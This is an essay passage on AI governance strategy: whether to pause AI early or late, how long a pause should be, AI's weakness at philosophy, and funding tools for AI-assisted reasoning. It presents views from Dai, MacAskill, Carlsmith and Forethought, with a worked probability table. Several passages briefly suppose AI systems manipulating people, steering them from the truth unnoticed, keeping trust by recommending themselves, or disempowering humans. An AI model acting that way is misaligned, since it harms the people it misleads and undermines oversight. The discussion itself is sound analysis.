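Dai wants a pause soon, but in the April 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant suggested that a pause might be ten times as useful if it came later, once AI could help with the problems people had paused to solve. Dai answered that without an early pause, the AIs available by then would speed up mathematics, technology and the manipulation of humans much more than philosophy. Dai also saw no reason to assume there could be only one pause, since an early one would create experience and institutions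 for the next.

Dai made the point about timing more sharply in a January 2026 comment on Carlsmith's essay about philosophy, arguing that if AIs overtake people in most areas but lag behind in philosophy, it will probably be too late to stop. Dai later added that a "narrow path" remained, in which the AIs might realise that they are bad at philosophy, understand what this implies, and advise people to pause. Dai expects AIs to lack this kind of strategic competence unless developers work on it.

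There is also a dispute about how long a pause has to be. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, supports slowing AI down at around human level, but thinks the benefits diminish quickly. On a logarithmic scale, going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from ten years to twenty, and it is far easier to achieve. Dai replied that people may have to solve several problems, and that failing at any of them could ruin the result. Dai's example uses the function

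f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

If x is the length of the pause in years and f is the chance of solving one problem, then the chance of solving four independent problems is f⁴:

| Pause | One problem | Four problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the second decade of a pause helps half as much as the first, while with four problems it helps slightly more than the first. But a short pause looks weak in the example mainly because the function assumes that the chance of failure takes ten years to halve. Extending a pause from six months to a year therefore adds less than two percentage points in either column. MacAskill could accept Dai's reasoning about several problems but think that each takes less time, especially with AI help. Dai has other reasons to favour a long pause, including the possibility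 that people will find ways to enhance human intelligence during it.

Carlsmith would first build AIs that don't go rogue, and use them for work that doesn't depend on a very human-like way of doing philosophy. He thinks this includes a lot of conceptual research, even arguing that a new system is safe. Those AIs could then help people with the more delicate questions. A commenter on Dai's post about hands was more optimistic, writing that if AIs merely avoid disempowering people, the world can eventually get round to "industrial production of high quality philosophy".

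In the January comment, Dai objected that people's judgements don't seem safe as a target for an AI that is much better at influencing people than they are at evaluating it. Dai also said that AI help in judging other AIs had looked underwhelming so far, at least in public reports, and that people disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would apparently have to impose their own philosophical tradition on everyone else, reproduce all the traditions with their mistakes, or find some compromise, and Dai found none of these acceptable. The objection about disagreement also applies to a pause, because people would still disagree at the end of it. Manipulation is a more specific problem for Carlsmith's order of work, because it raises a delicate question at the first step.

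A funder could instead try to make AI better at philosophy, or at helping people think. Forethought argues that many useful tools for this could work with existing models and are missing only because nobody has put in the effort. As AI takes over more of the development work, the remaining obstacles will include a lack of computing power, public trust and ground truth. Forethought therefore suggests starting now on jobs that AI won't necessarily speed up, such as collecting examples of wise decisions or recording researchers' internal discussions. It also wants better-resourced organisations, such as AI companies and governments, to take an interest early.

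The spending could backfire. Forethought worries most that powerful tools will steer people away from the truth unnoticed, and that a tool will win people's trust early and keep it by recommending itself. It is least worried about the first danger in forecasting, where a tool can build up a record of correct predictions, and most worried about it in conceptual research. Spending therefore seems riskiest where philosophy most needs it. For conceptual research, Forethought suggests looking for ways to train a model against itself that people have some reason to think would lead to truth, but it admits that it has no clear picture of a solution.

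Better general models could help too. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* claims that fairly ordinary capabilities work can make models more useful for conceptual alignment research, if they stay about as aligned as they are now. But the gap still grows if the same work makes them even more useful for building the next model.

Others would rather exploit the gap than close it. In May 2026 some AI safety writers argued that AI would be close to superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, and that hardly anyone was preparing to spend $100 million worth of computing on proving theorems relevant to safety. They thought better theory would help safety more than capabilities. Theory has contributed little to deep learning over the past two decades, which gives this view some support, but that may only be because nobody has proved the useful theorems yet.

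AI's record in mathematics makes the proposal more practical than it would have been a year earlier. But people who use Lean already face its main limit, since a computer can check a proof but not whether the theorem is the one they meant to prove. Similarly, a proof that an AI will never perform an action on a list of forbidden ones doesn't rule out harmful actions that the list omits or defines badly. To include manipulation, people would first have to define it, which is a philosophical problem.

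People could also try to avoid any decision they can't undo. MacAskill argued in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that nobody knows enough about the best possible future to aim straight for it, and that locking in today's best guesses could make today's errors permanent. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post had similarly suggested that different groups live by different answers and revise them over time, without anyone settling a question for the whole universe. The commenter accepted that this could waste enormous opportunities but thought it would also avoid enormous mistakes. Another commenter worried that if groups divided things up, everyone might be horrified by what someone else did with their share.

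Waiting would ease the pressure for quick answers, though Dai thinks it fairly likely that people will need at least a century, and a "long reflection" could take thousands or millions of years. Waiting would also be hard to achieve, because everyone with the power to make an irreversible decision would have to hold back, including those who expect a rival to go first. They would also have to recognise such decisions in time. For example, if a company sells the first million digital minds as office software, nobody may realise until later that it has made such a decision.
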